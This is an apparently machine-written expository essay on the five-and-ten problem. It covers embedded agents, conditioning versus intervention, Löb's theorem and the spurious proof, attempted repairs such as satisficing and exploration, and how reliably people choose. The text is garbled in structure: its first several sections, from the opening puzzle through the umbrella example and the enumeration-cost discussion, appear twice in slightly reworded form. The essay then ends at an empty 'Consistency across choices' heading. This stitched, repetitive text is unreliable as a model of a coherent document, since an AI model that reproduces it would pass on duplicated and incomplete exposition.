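# How people choose reliably where idealised formal agents fail

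## What is the puzzle about human and formal choosers?

The five-and-ten problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only to end up with as much money as possible. It should obviously take the $10, and people do. But in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show that some reasonable-looking formal agents take the $5 after a logically valid proof that taking the $10 would get them nothing. They remark that humans don't seem to have this trouble, so human decision-making must be doing something that we don't yet understand.

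In the discussion of an earlier web version, *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018) (abramdemski is Demski's username), a reader named Konstantin Surkov asked which part of human reasoning resists formalisation, since a human also reasons about his own actions and easily takes the $10. Demski's answer starts from a person who already knows that she will take the $10 and considers what would happen if she took the $5. If she thinks only about the world outside her, she concludes that she would have $5. If she also thinks about herself, she may conclude something absurd, for instance that she would have to be blind. The absurdity does no harm, because it concerns the option that she is right to reject. A formal agent can instead know that it is about to take the $5 and hold an absurd belief about the $10.

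This narrows the puzzle to why people's strange beliefs are so seldom about the better option. People need not have sensible beliefs about every option they pass over. Demski and Garrabrant offer the human side of the comparison as an everyday observation, without an experiment to test it. No person has ever had the complete description of their own workings that these formal agents can inspect.

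### The idealised formal agent

The formal agent that goes wrong consists of a set of options, a model of what each option leads to, a utility function that gives better outcomes higher scores, and a rule that picks the option with the highest score. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the procedure as going through all the available actions, calculating the utility to expect from each, and selecting the action with the most. Mathematicians write the last step as "arg max", meaning the input for which a function takes its largest value.

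Since an agent is usually unsure what an option will lead to, it has to average. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option, all added up. Suppose that Anna is leaving the house, the chance of rain is 30%, and her utilities are these:

| | Rain | No rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the umbrella | 6 | 9 |
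| Leaves the umbrella | 0 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. An idealised formal agent with Anna's utilities therefore takes the umbrella, even though it would be slightly better off without it on most days.

The full model requires more than this arithmetic. In the version in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the agent's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability exactly, so it is certain of everything that follows from its evidence. The textbook illustrates how far people are from this with an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. Anyone who can multiply has all the information needed. The ideal agent would answer "181 and 457" at once, but most people would fail to win the money.

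### Outside the world and inside it

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show what the model assumes. One, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. He can therefore choose by looking for the input with the best output.

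The best-known mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI treats every computable world as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist, an agent that assumes it acts on its environment from outside. AIXI is not computable, so no world it considers contains anything like AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses, and theorems that assume it is no longer apply.

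Emmy, the other character, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about, smaller than that world, and able to reason about herself. She is inside her environment, with no function to feed inputs into, and which action she takes is a fact about that environment. She will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to say that the others would have been worse. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, where the one-line recipe doesn't define which actions the agent "could" take or what "would happen" if it took one that it is not going to take.

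### Three ways of supposing that someone acts

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something false were true. Here, the false supposition is nearly always that an agent acts differently from how it actually will. Theorists have two standard methods for evaluating counterfactuals, conditioning and intervention, and the example of Anna's umbrella shows how much the two methods' answers can differ.

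Suppose Anna listens to the forecast each morning and usually takes her umbrella when it predicts rain. It rains on 80% of the days she takes it and 10% of the days she doesn't. She takes it two days in seven, so it rains on 30% of days overall. A neighbour who missed the forecast sees her walk out with the umbrella and sensibly raises his estimate of rain from 30% to 80%. He is conditioning on her act, which means he updates his beliefs on learning that it occurs, including his beliefs about what caused it.

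On another morning, before Anna has decided anything, the neighbour pushes the umbrella into her hand. This is an intervention, which sets the act from outside and so changes beliefs about its effects but not about its causes. The neighbour now expects Anna to stay dry if it rains, but he has learned nothing about the weather, so his estimate of the chance of rain stays at 30%.

Finally, Anna leaves the umbrella behind and comes home soaked. She says that if she had taken it, she would have stayed dry. This is a counterfactual, because she imagines having taken the umbrella while keeping the rain as it was.

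The neighbour, still without a forecast, now asks which act is better for Anna. If he conditions, taking the umbrella scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 and leaving it scores 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she should leave it. If he imagines an intervention, the scores are again 8.1 for taking it and 7 for leaving it, so she should take it. Conditioning gives the umbrella a lower score because Anna's taking it is a sign of rain, even though it doesn't cause rain. The philosopher David Lewis called choosing in this way "an irrational policy of managing the news". The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that agents who know themselves well enough can mostly avoid it. The example shows why one might think so, since Anna has already heard the forecast and learns nothing more about the weather from seeing herself reach for the umbrella. Soares and Fallenstein answer with a blackmail case in which, they argue,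 this defence fails.

Anna's evening remark seems better read as a claim about intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined exactly. His method is to draw a graph of causes and effects, cut the arrows that lead into the act, set the act directly, and follow the arrows that lead out of it. An embedded agent can use this method only if somebody has already marked one point on the graph as "the act". A sufficiently detailed description of the world contains only neurons or transistors and no such point, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for drawing the boundary.

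### Two failures, and why they are separate

The first reason the idealised agent fails is that exhaustive enumeration, which means evaluating every possible option before choosing, can take too long. Suppose a person may invite any selection from 30 acquaintances to a party. Each is either invited or not, so there are 2^30 possible guest lists, about 1.07 billion. Van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec (2005), in *Sources of complexity in subset choice*, assume that each elementary mental operation takes a tenth of a second. At that rate, 2^30 operations take 3.4 years, and the 2^50 needed for 50 items take 3.5 million years. Running a thousand operations in parallel helps surprisingly little, raising the number of items a person can handle in five minutes from 11 to 21.

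Shortcuts depend on the values having some structure. If the worth of a set is just the sum of the worths of its members, one can judge each item separately, and 30 items take three seconds. But a set is often worth more or less than that sum. In van Rooij and colleagues' pizza example, ham and pineapple may be worth more together than apart, and pepperoni and salami less. If the values follow no pattern at all, only checking every set guarantees finding the best one.

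I don't think any of this counts against the theory. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues, the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which act to choose, not how to find it, so a person who acts well out of habit satisfies it perfectly. The amount of computation required is therefore a problem for enumeration as a procedure, not for the standard of good choice. But this doesn't explain how people find the right act without calculating.

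## What is the puzzle about human and formal choosers?

The five-and-ten problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only to end up with as much money as possible. Obviously it should take the $10, and people do. But in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show that some reasonable-looking formal agents take the $5, after a logically valid proof that if they take the $10, they get nothing. They remark that humans don't seem to have this trouble, so human decision-making seems to involve something we don't yet understand.

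In the discussion of an earlier web version, *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), a reader named Konstantin Surkov pointed out that a human also reasons about his own actions and easily takes the $10, and asked which part of that process is hard to formalise. Demski (username abramdemski) answered with the example of a person who already knows that she will take the $10 and considers what would happen if she took the $5. If she thinks only about the world outside her, she concludes that she would have $5. If she also thinks about herself, she may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. The absurd conclusion does no harm, because it concerns the option she is right to reject. A formal agent can instead know that it is about to take the $5 and hold its absurd belief about the $10.

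People need not have sensible beliefs about every option they pass over. The puzzle is why their strange beliefs are so seldom about the better option. Demski and Garrabrant offer the human side of the comparison as an everyday observation and ran no experiment to test it. People also differ from these formal agents in that no person has ever had a complete description of their own workings to inspect.

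### The idealised formal agent

The idealised formal agent has four parts: a set of options, a model of what each option leads to, a utility function that scores each outcome (higher is better), and a rule that picks the option with the highest score. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the procedure as going through all the available actions, calculating the expected utility of each, and selecting the action with the most. Mathematicians write the last step as "arg max", the input that gives a function its largest value.

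Since an agent is usually unsure what an option will lead to, it has to average. To get the expected utility of an option, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the option, and adds up the results. Suppose that Anna is leaving the house, the chance of rain is 30%, and her utilities are these:

| | Rain | No rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the umbrella | 6 | 9 |
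| Leaves the umbrella | 0 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. An idealised formal agent with Anna's utilities takes the umbrella, even though it would be slightly better off without it on most days.

The full model requires more than this arithmetic. In the version in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the agent's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability exactly, so it is certain of everything that follows from its evidence. To show how far people are from this, the textbook imagines an offer of £100 for giving the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone who can multiply has all the information needed, but most people would fail to win the money, while the ideal agent would answer "181 and 457" at once.

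### Outside the world and inside it

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show what the model assumes. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He interacts with it only through the screen and controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. He can simply look for the input with the best output.

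The best-known mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI treats every computable world as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, an agent that takes itself to be acting on its environment from outside. AIXI is not computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains an exact copy of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is missing from the first one's hypotheses, and theorems that assume it is among them no longer apply.

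Emmy, the other character, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about, smaller than that world, and able to reason about herself. She has no function to feed inputs into, and which action she takes is one more fact about her environment. She will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to say that the others would have been worse. Soares and Fallenstein describe this difficulty for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, where the one-line recipe does not define which actions the agent "could" take or what "would happen" if it took one that it is not going to take.

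### Conditioning, intervention and counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something false were true. In decision theory, the false condition is usually that the agent takes an action it will not take. Theorists have two standard methods for working out such claims, conditioning and intervention, and the example of Anna's umbrella shows how much their answers can differ.

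Suppose Anna listens to the forecast each morning and usually takes her umbrella when it predicts rain. It rains on 80% of the days she takes it and 10% of the days she leaves it. She takes it two days in seven, so it rains on 30% of days overall. A neighbour who missed the forecast sees her walk out with the umbrella and sensibly raises his estimate of rain from 30% to 80%. He is conditioning, which means updating his beliefs on learning that the act occurs, including what the act reveals about its causes.

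On another morning, again without a forecast, the neighbour pushes the umbrella into Anna's hand before she has decided anything. This is an intervention, which sets the act from outside and so changes beliefs about its effects but not about its causes. The neighbour now expects Anna to stay dry if it rains, but he has learned nothing about the weather, so his estimate of the chance of rain stays at 30%.

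Then one evening Anna comes home soaked, having left the umbrella behind, and says that if she had taken it she would have stayed dry. Her statement is a counterfactual, in which she imagines having taken the umbrella but leaves the rain as it was.

The neighbour could also ask which act is better for Anna. If he conditions, taking the umbrella scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 and leaving it scores 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she should leave it. If he imagines an intervention, taking it again scores 8.1 and leaving it 7, so she should take it. Conditioning lowers the umbrella's score because Anna tends to take it on rainy days, even though taking it doesn't cause rain. The philosopher David Lewis called choosing by conditioning "an irrational policy of managing the news". Another philosopher, Ellery Eells, argued that agents who know themselves well enough can mostly avoid this. Anna, for example,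 has already heard the forecast, so she learns nothing more about the weather from noticing that she is reaching for the umbrella. Soares and Fallenstein reply with a blackmail case in which, they argue, this defence fails.

Intervention looks like the better reading of Anna's evening remark. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined intervention exactly. One draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows leading into the act, sets the act by hand and follows the arrows leading out. An embedded agent can use this method only if somebody has already marked one point on the graph as "the act". A sufficiently detailed description of the world contains only neurons or transistors, with no such point, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that there is an obvious way to draw the boundary.

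### Two separate failures

The first problem for the idealised agent is that exhaustive enumeration, which means evaluating every possible option before choosing, can take too long. Suppose that a person may invite any of 30 acquaintances to a party. Each is either invited or not, so there are 2^30 possible guest lists, about 1.07 billion. In *Sources of complexity in subset choice*, van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec (2005) assume that each elementary mental operation takes a tenth of a second. At that rate, 2^30 operations take 3.4 years, and the 2^50 operations needed for 50 acquaintances take 3.5 million years. Doing many operations at once helps little. In five minutes, a person could handle 11 items by doing one operation at a time, and only 21 by doing a thousand in parallel.

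Shortcuts depend on the values having some structure. If the worth of a set is the sum of the worths of its members, the chooser can judge each item separately, and 30 items take three seconds. But items often affect each other's worth. In van Rooij and colleagues' example of pizza toppings, ham and pineapple may be worth more together than apart, and pepperoni and salami less. If the chooser knows of no pattern in the values, only checking every set guarantees finding the best one.

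*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* insists that the principle of maximising expected utility settles which act to choose but leaves open how to find it. A person who chooses the right act out of habit therefore satisfies the principle fully. The amount of computation that enumeration requires is a problem with the procedure and leaves the standard of good choice intact. This distinction still doesn't explain how anyone finds the right act without calculating.

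People do come close to the best choice. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Participants submitted an average of 14 different sets per problem, though each problem allowed an average of 1,381 full knapsacks. They reached 97.4% of the best possible value. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, since filling the knapsack at random would have reached 85.3%, and participants found the optimum in only 37.4% of attempts.

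The other failure concerns self-knowledge, and it remains even with two options and unlimited time. More time can make it worse, since the agent in Demski and Garrabrant's main example takes the $5 only if it searches long enough to find the faulty proof. Agents that use probabilities have a related difficulty. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, that act has probability zero, and conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't ensure a sensible answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects bad results from going right because it would do so only if it were insane. If it always goes left for that reason, it is making a mistake, since the same reasoning would apply however pleasant the right path was.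 Its estimate for the right path is a spurious counterfactual, a false estimate of an option's result that arises only because the agent will not take that option.

In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess by searching the tree of all legal moves, which no machine could do in practice. The article *unbounded analysis* calls this an unbounded solution, meaning that we know how to solve the problem with unlimited computing power and lack only a way to do it with less. By contrast, unlimited computing power doesn't help with the five-and-ten problem until someone has specified what to compute. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists finding a theory of counterfactuals that always identifies the best action as an open problem.

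Fixing one failure therefore may not fix the other. Cutting a billion options down to a handful saves much of the computation, but the five-and-ten problem arises even with a handful. Conversely, researchers have used a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI that can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach to embeddedness, but they consider it a serious limitation that it still assumes unbounded computation. For each mechanism that might explain human success, we therefore have to ask which of the two failures it addresses.

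### What would count as an explanation

A chooser is reliable if it regularly takes the better option when it has enough information to tell which is better. Someone who wants money, sees a $5 bill and a larger one, and takes the $5 has chosen unreliably. Buying a house with a crack in the foundations that no survey could have found does not count as unreliable, because the buyer lacked the information. A reliable chooser can still make errors, and people make many, some of them systematic. Someone given ten seconds to find the prime factors of 82,717 is an awkward case, because they have enough information but not enough time. It seems best to attribute that failure to the time the calculation takes.

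The theorists who pose the puzzle are mostly not trying to design a program to run. Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a computer scientist whose abstract model is too slow for a programmer colleague to use. She never meant to run it, but wants to understand something that will also matter for models that can be run. They also caution that assuming unlimited computation sometimes makes a model too unlike what it was meant to explain. All four theorists wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. MIRI selects its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example with lots of computing power and very simple goals. This excludes failures caused by limited computing power and keeps those that would remain without that limit, so these theorists write much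 more about the two banknotes than about guest lists.

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) presents the question as a puzzle about what agency is, and does not link it directly to particular faults in future machines. It also notes that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of agency, so human choosers are a working example without an explanation. Soares and Fallenstein say that a formal understanding of such a system should include a precise statement of the problem it solves and a reason to expect its method to solve it. By that standard, someone explaining how people arrive at the $10 must identify the habit or shortcut they use, and also show why it leads to the better option and under what conditions it would stop doing so.

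## How can an agent that reasons correctly about itself take $5 over $10?

The mistake is easiest to see without mathematics, which is how *5-and-10*, a wiki entry on the web forum LessWrong, first presents the problem. An agent knows that it always takes whichever option is worth more money. It imagines taking the $5 and reasons that, since it only ever takes the better option, the $5 must be worth more than the $10. So it takes the $5. The agent's belief about itself is true, but it goes wrong by using that belief to work out what the $5 is worth instead of reading the amount on the bill.

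Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, gave a similar example in 2009. An agent can take actions A1, A2 and so on, each worth the number in its name. It correctly values A7 at 7, then supposes that it chooses A6. Because it maximises value and knows that A7 is worth 7, it wrongly infers that A6 must be worth at least 7. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed treating the choice as an intervention, so that supposing the agent chooses A6 gives it no evidence about A6's value. Drescher agreed that this avoids the mistake. He had meant the example to show only that anyone who supposes an act has to specify what to hold fixed.

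An agent has to think about acts it won't perform. In Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), an agent in a deterministic world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It never goes towards the cliff because it works out that it would fall if it did. Drescher offered no formal theory of what "would" means here.

Benja Fallenstein then noticed that the trouble also affects agents that accept only valid proofs. Vladimir Slepnev gave a worked example of this in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). UDT is updateless decision theory, and the agents here choose by searching for proofs of what their own actions imply. The version in *Embedded Agency* is shorter and easier to follow.

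### The two programs

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent A and a universe U, both of them computer programs. In slightly simplified form, they are:

```
A:  For a limited time, look for proofs of statements like this:
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        with x and y chosen from 0, 5 and 10
    If one of the proofs has x > y, return 5
    If none does, return 10

U:  If A() = 5, return 5
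    If A() = 10, return 10
```

"A()" is the agent program's output, the bill it takes, and "U()" is the money the agent ends up with. The universe program pays out the bill that the agent took. The arrow is the material conditional, the "if" of formal logic, and "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false.

The agent tries out values for x and y, looking for a proof that taking the $5 pays x and taking the $10 pays y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default, without needing a proof. The two programs refer to each other, and A also refers to itself. Programmers can arrange this by quining, a technique that lets a program work with its own source code.

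One would expect the search to find no proof that taking 5 pays more, because U is defined to give 5 for taking 5 and 10 for taking 10.

### Löb's theorem and the faulty proof

The proof exists because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □X meaning "X is provable", it is:

□(□P → P) → □P

If a formal system can prove that P is true if P is provable in that system, then it can prove P. This result, Löb's theorem, applies to systems that can express ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

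By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only about statements it can already prove. This is strange, because one might expect a good system to prove it about any statement. The theorem is also easy to misread. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* includes a puzzle in which readers look for the flaw in an argument that every unprovable statement is true, including 2 = 1. The flaw is that the argument relies only on "□P → P" being true, while the theorem requires the system to prove it.

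Now let P be the statement "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A searches long enough to find a proof. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and A takes the $5.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A takes 10" is false. A material conditional with a false first part is true whatever its second part is, so the second half of P is true as well. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.
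5. P is therefore true if it is provable. The proof system can establish this for itself, because the steps so far use only the two programs and the rules of logic.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, and the supposition in step 1 is no longer needed.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent can take the $5 because of a spurious proof. The proof is logically valid, but it leads the agent to act on the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing", which is true only because the agent takes the $5.

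The paper's account of step 4 contains a slip. Demski and Garrabrant write that a false proposition implies everything, "including the universe outputting 5". That is true, but the argument needs the universe to output 0, as a reader called TurnTrout suggested in the discussion of the web version. If the agent proved only that taking either bill yields 5, x would not be greater than y, and the agent would take the $10 by default.

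Step 2 also relies on an unstated assumption that A searches for long enough to find a proof of P. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but A stops searching at some point. If it stops before finding a proof of P, it takes the $10. A complete argument therefore needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, and a limit high enough to allow a proof of P. Demski and Garrabrant leave this out and say only that the agent always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

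Several readers of the web version wondered why the same trick doesn't prove that A takes the $10. A takes the $5 if it finds one proof favouring it, but takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. Suppose there were a proof that 10 pays 10 and 5 pays 0. To show that A would then take the $10, the proof system would have to prove that it can't also prove a claim favouring the $5, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that. Eigil Rischel, who had raised the question, worked this out after a reply from another reader, Gurkenglas.

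Slepnev's example shows that an agent can take the worse action even if it doesn't search for proofs itself. His agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. One action is worth 5 and any other is worth 10. The program looks for a proof that the action worth 5 is best, and finds one by the same use of Löb's theorem. The proof is valid, so the agent takes the worse action. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make an agent like this choose any action.

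### Why more thought does not correct the error

By reading U, the agent in *Embedded Agency* can also prove that taking the $10 pays $10. A commenter on the forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* objects that this statement is just as easy to prove as the one about the $5. That is correct, but it doesn't contradict the spurious statement that taking the $10 pays $0. Together, the two statements about the $10 imply only that the agent doesn't take it, which is true. More reasoning will therefore never produce a contradiction that could alert the agent to its error.

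As *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* points out, a later version of the agent, or an outsider with more computing power, may be able to work out which act the agent takes. From that point of view, every material conditional about the other acts is vacuously true, so none helps to judge whether the agent chose well.

Experience doesn't help either if the agent never takes the $10. Someone who wrongly believes a restaurant is bad, and so never eats there, can keep the false belief for life. The agent is in a slightly worse position, because avoiding the $10 makes the statement it relied on true.

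### Changing how the agent searches

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default and the $5 the action that follows a proof. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two actions pay and take the better one, so its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the $10 in this universe, because the genuine proof is very short.

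This repair fails in a more complicated universe. Slepnev imagines adding a long computation to the part of the program that pays 10. A genuine proof of what the action pays has to follow this computation to the end, but a spurious proof can skip it because it relies on the agent never reaching that part of the program. The spurious proof is then shorter, so an agent that prefers short proofs takes the wrong action. Slepnev adds that if the computation ended in a payment of 0, the spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action for a bad reason. Someone could build an agent with this fault by accident. Demski remarks in the web discussion that designers of theorem provers usually treat proofs as fixed things to be found, and don't ask whether the order of the search affects which statements are true.

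The length of a proof can mislead about what an action would have paid, even without padding. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays 10. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, because it would let Peano arithmetic prove its own consistency. The agent therefore takes action 2, and there is a fairly short proof that action 1 would pay 0. Yet it seems natural to say that action 1 would have paid 10, since nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

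Searching in a different order works better. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a procedure that starts with the best outcome, checks whether each action provably leads to it, and moves on to the next-best outcome only if none does. The procedure can go wrong when it evaluates another agent's actions. In their example, the other agent's program always takes the action Low, although Med would give a better outcome and High the best. The procedure can prove that this agent never takes Med, so it can also prove, vacuously, that taking Med leads to the best outcome. If it checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best action.

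An agent using this procedure can safely reason about itself, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) had already discussed. Suppose the agent could prove that it will not take some action. It could then prove, vacuously, that this action leads to the best outcome, so it would have to take either that action or another that provably leads there. Taking the first would contradict the proof, so it takes the other. Because it does take that action, the proof about the action's outcome is not vacuous, and the agent gets the best outcome. If there is no action that the agent provably avoids, no proof about its actions can be vacuous in this way. The reasoning resembles the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it won't take an option must take it. The procedure needs an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists, and it works only where the outcomes of actions are provable.

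Another way to avoid the problem is to stop comparing options. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action it can prove to be good enough, such as one that pays at least 7. It needs a proof only about the action it takes, and because it does take that action, the statement it proves can't be vacuously true. A satisficer with a threshold of 7 will never take the $5, though one with a threshold of 4 might. Fallenstein also warns that the problem returns for an agent with a fallback option that it gives up only when it can prove another option better. That agent has to compare the two, and its proof about the fallback becomes vacuous as soon as it switches. The agent in *Embedded Agency* is of this kind, and its fallback is the $10.

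### Using probabilities instead of proofs

All of these agents rely on formal proofs, so one might hope that an agent using probabilities would avoid the problem. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome B, given an act A, is:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

An ideal agent that knows its own program and all of the program's inputs is certain which act it will take, so every other act has probability 0. For those acts, the formula gives the 0/0 described earlier, which leaves their values undefined. An agent with imperfect logic can also come to know what it will do, and then it has the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it would mean to define the missing values. A deterministic program can return a different answer only if some law of logic fails, and nobody has said which law should fail or what else would change with it.

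If an agent allows for hardware failure, it is never certain of its own behaviour, so it gives no available action a probability of zero. Its estimate of an action's value can still be badly wrong, as the cosmic-ray example shows. Suppose the left path is worth 5 to the agent and the right path is worth 10. The agent goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which has a probability of one in a million, and in that case it does itself harm worth −100. The expected utility conditional on going right is well-defined, but it is −100, so the agent goes left. The estimate would still be −100 if the right path were worth 1,000 to a healthy agent.

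Now suppose that the agent also has some chance r of going right while healthy. Its estimate for the right path becomes an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely they are:

(10 × r − 100 × 0.000001) / (r + 0.000001)

This is more than 5 only if r is greater than 0.000021. The agent will therefore prefer the right path only if it already thinks it is more than 21 times as likely to go right undamaged as to be damaged. The surer it is of going left, the worse the right path looks to it, although the path itself hasn't changed.

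Uncertainty doesn't reliably block the spurious proof either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often still go through the whole faulty argument for the case where it does.

Gurkenglas proposed a cleverer use of small probabilities. The agent always leaves a tiny probability, ε, of taking each bill, and it looks for proofs of how its average payoff depends on the probabilities it chooses. Suppose it found a proof that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays nothing. It would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and expect an average of 5 − 5ε dollars. Its real average would be 5 + 5ε dollars, because taking the $10 would actually pay $10. Acting on the false statement would no longer make it true, so Löb's theorem would not apply.

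Garrabrant replied that this is forced exploration, because the agent does sometimes take the $10. He also thought that the faulty argument could come back through the agent's surroundings. For example, the agent might have a twin that runs the same program, with both paid nothing if they choose differently. The agent ignores proofs about its own action, but it may still prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the $5, and then taking the $10 looks worthless. Gurkenglas answered that the twin also has at least a tiny probability of taking each bill, so nobody can prove which one it will take. Garrabrant's underlying objection is that the proposal depends on a line between the agent and the rest of the world, and whoever draws that line could put it in the wrong place.

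### Is the problem an artefact of an odd program?

Many readers suspect that the agent is simply badly written. In the web discussion, Ian Televan argues that A was never defined to maximise anything, so its taking the $5 is no surprise. A commenter on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* says that picking the best of the things one can prove is a different rule from evaluating the decision to pass up the $5. Abe Dillon, another reader of the web version, sees the problem as just an example of the well-known brittleness of logic-based systems, which engineers have largely abandoned for statistical ones in real-world problems.

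Demski accepts that A doesn't compute a maximum. The problem never supplies a function from actions to payoffs for A to maximise directly, so the fair test is whether A does well. It does badly, although its program looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't met spurious proofs, and someone had seriously proposed a similar one. Dillon is right that few engineers would build this agent, but the cosmic-ray example contains no formal proofs, and an agent's forecast of its own behaviour still corrupts its estimate of an option. Proofs make the error permanent and easy to demonstrate. In both cases, it is hard to define what would happen if the agent acted otherwise.

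The agent can also avoid the problem easily by reasoning only about U and ignoring what it knows about its own program. It then sees that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explores a related idea, in which the agent asks how other agents, not itself, would do in its place. A commenter there suggests that this blocks step 5 of the argument, since the proof system can no longer show that P would be true if it were provable. Such repairs work for two banknotes, but they require somebody to have separated the agent from the rest of the world beforehand, and Demski and Garrabrant consider that separation most of the difficulty. A person who sets the problem makes the separation without noticing, by describing a situation with a place left open for an agent, but the agent inside the situation is given no such opening.

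Demski and Garrabrant are willing to consider that there are no objectively correct counterfactuals and that agents invent them. They don't think this would remove the puzzle, because real agents still do something when they decide, and it usually works. Televan came close to describing this process when he examined his own thinking. When he imagined an option he was determined to reject, he found himself "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never choose it. If he had thought harder, he would have noticed that the imagined situation was impossible, but he got the right answer without noticing. Demski said the intuition made sense to him and that many people probably share it. He thinks the remaining problem is to specify formally what an agent should be blind to, so that it reliably gets good results.

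## How reliable are people's choices?

People obviously prefer a $10 bill to a $5 bill when both are in front of them. But psychologists and economists have tested many similar choices, and people do surprisingly badly on some of them.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For anyone who wants money, $10 dominates $5, so the five-and-ten problem is a test of dominance. Many choices have no dominant option. For these, researchers can instead check whether a person's choices could all serve the same preferences (consistency) or how close the person came to the best possible result (quality). A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who always took the smaller of two bills would be perfectly consistent but would always get less money. In Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack experiment, people usually missed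 the best set of items but came close to its value.

### Consistency across choices

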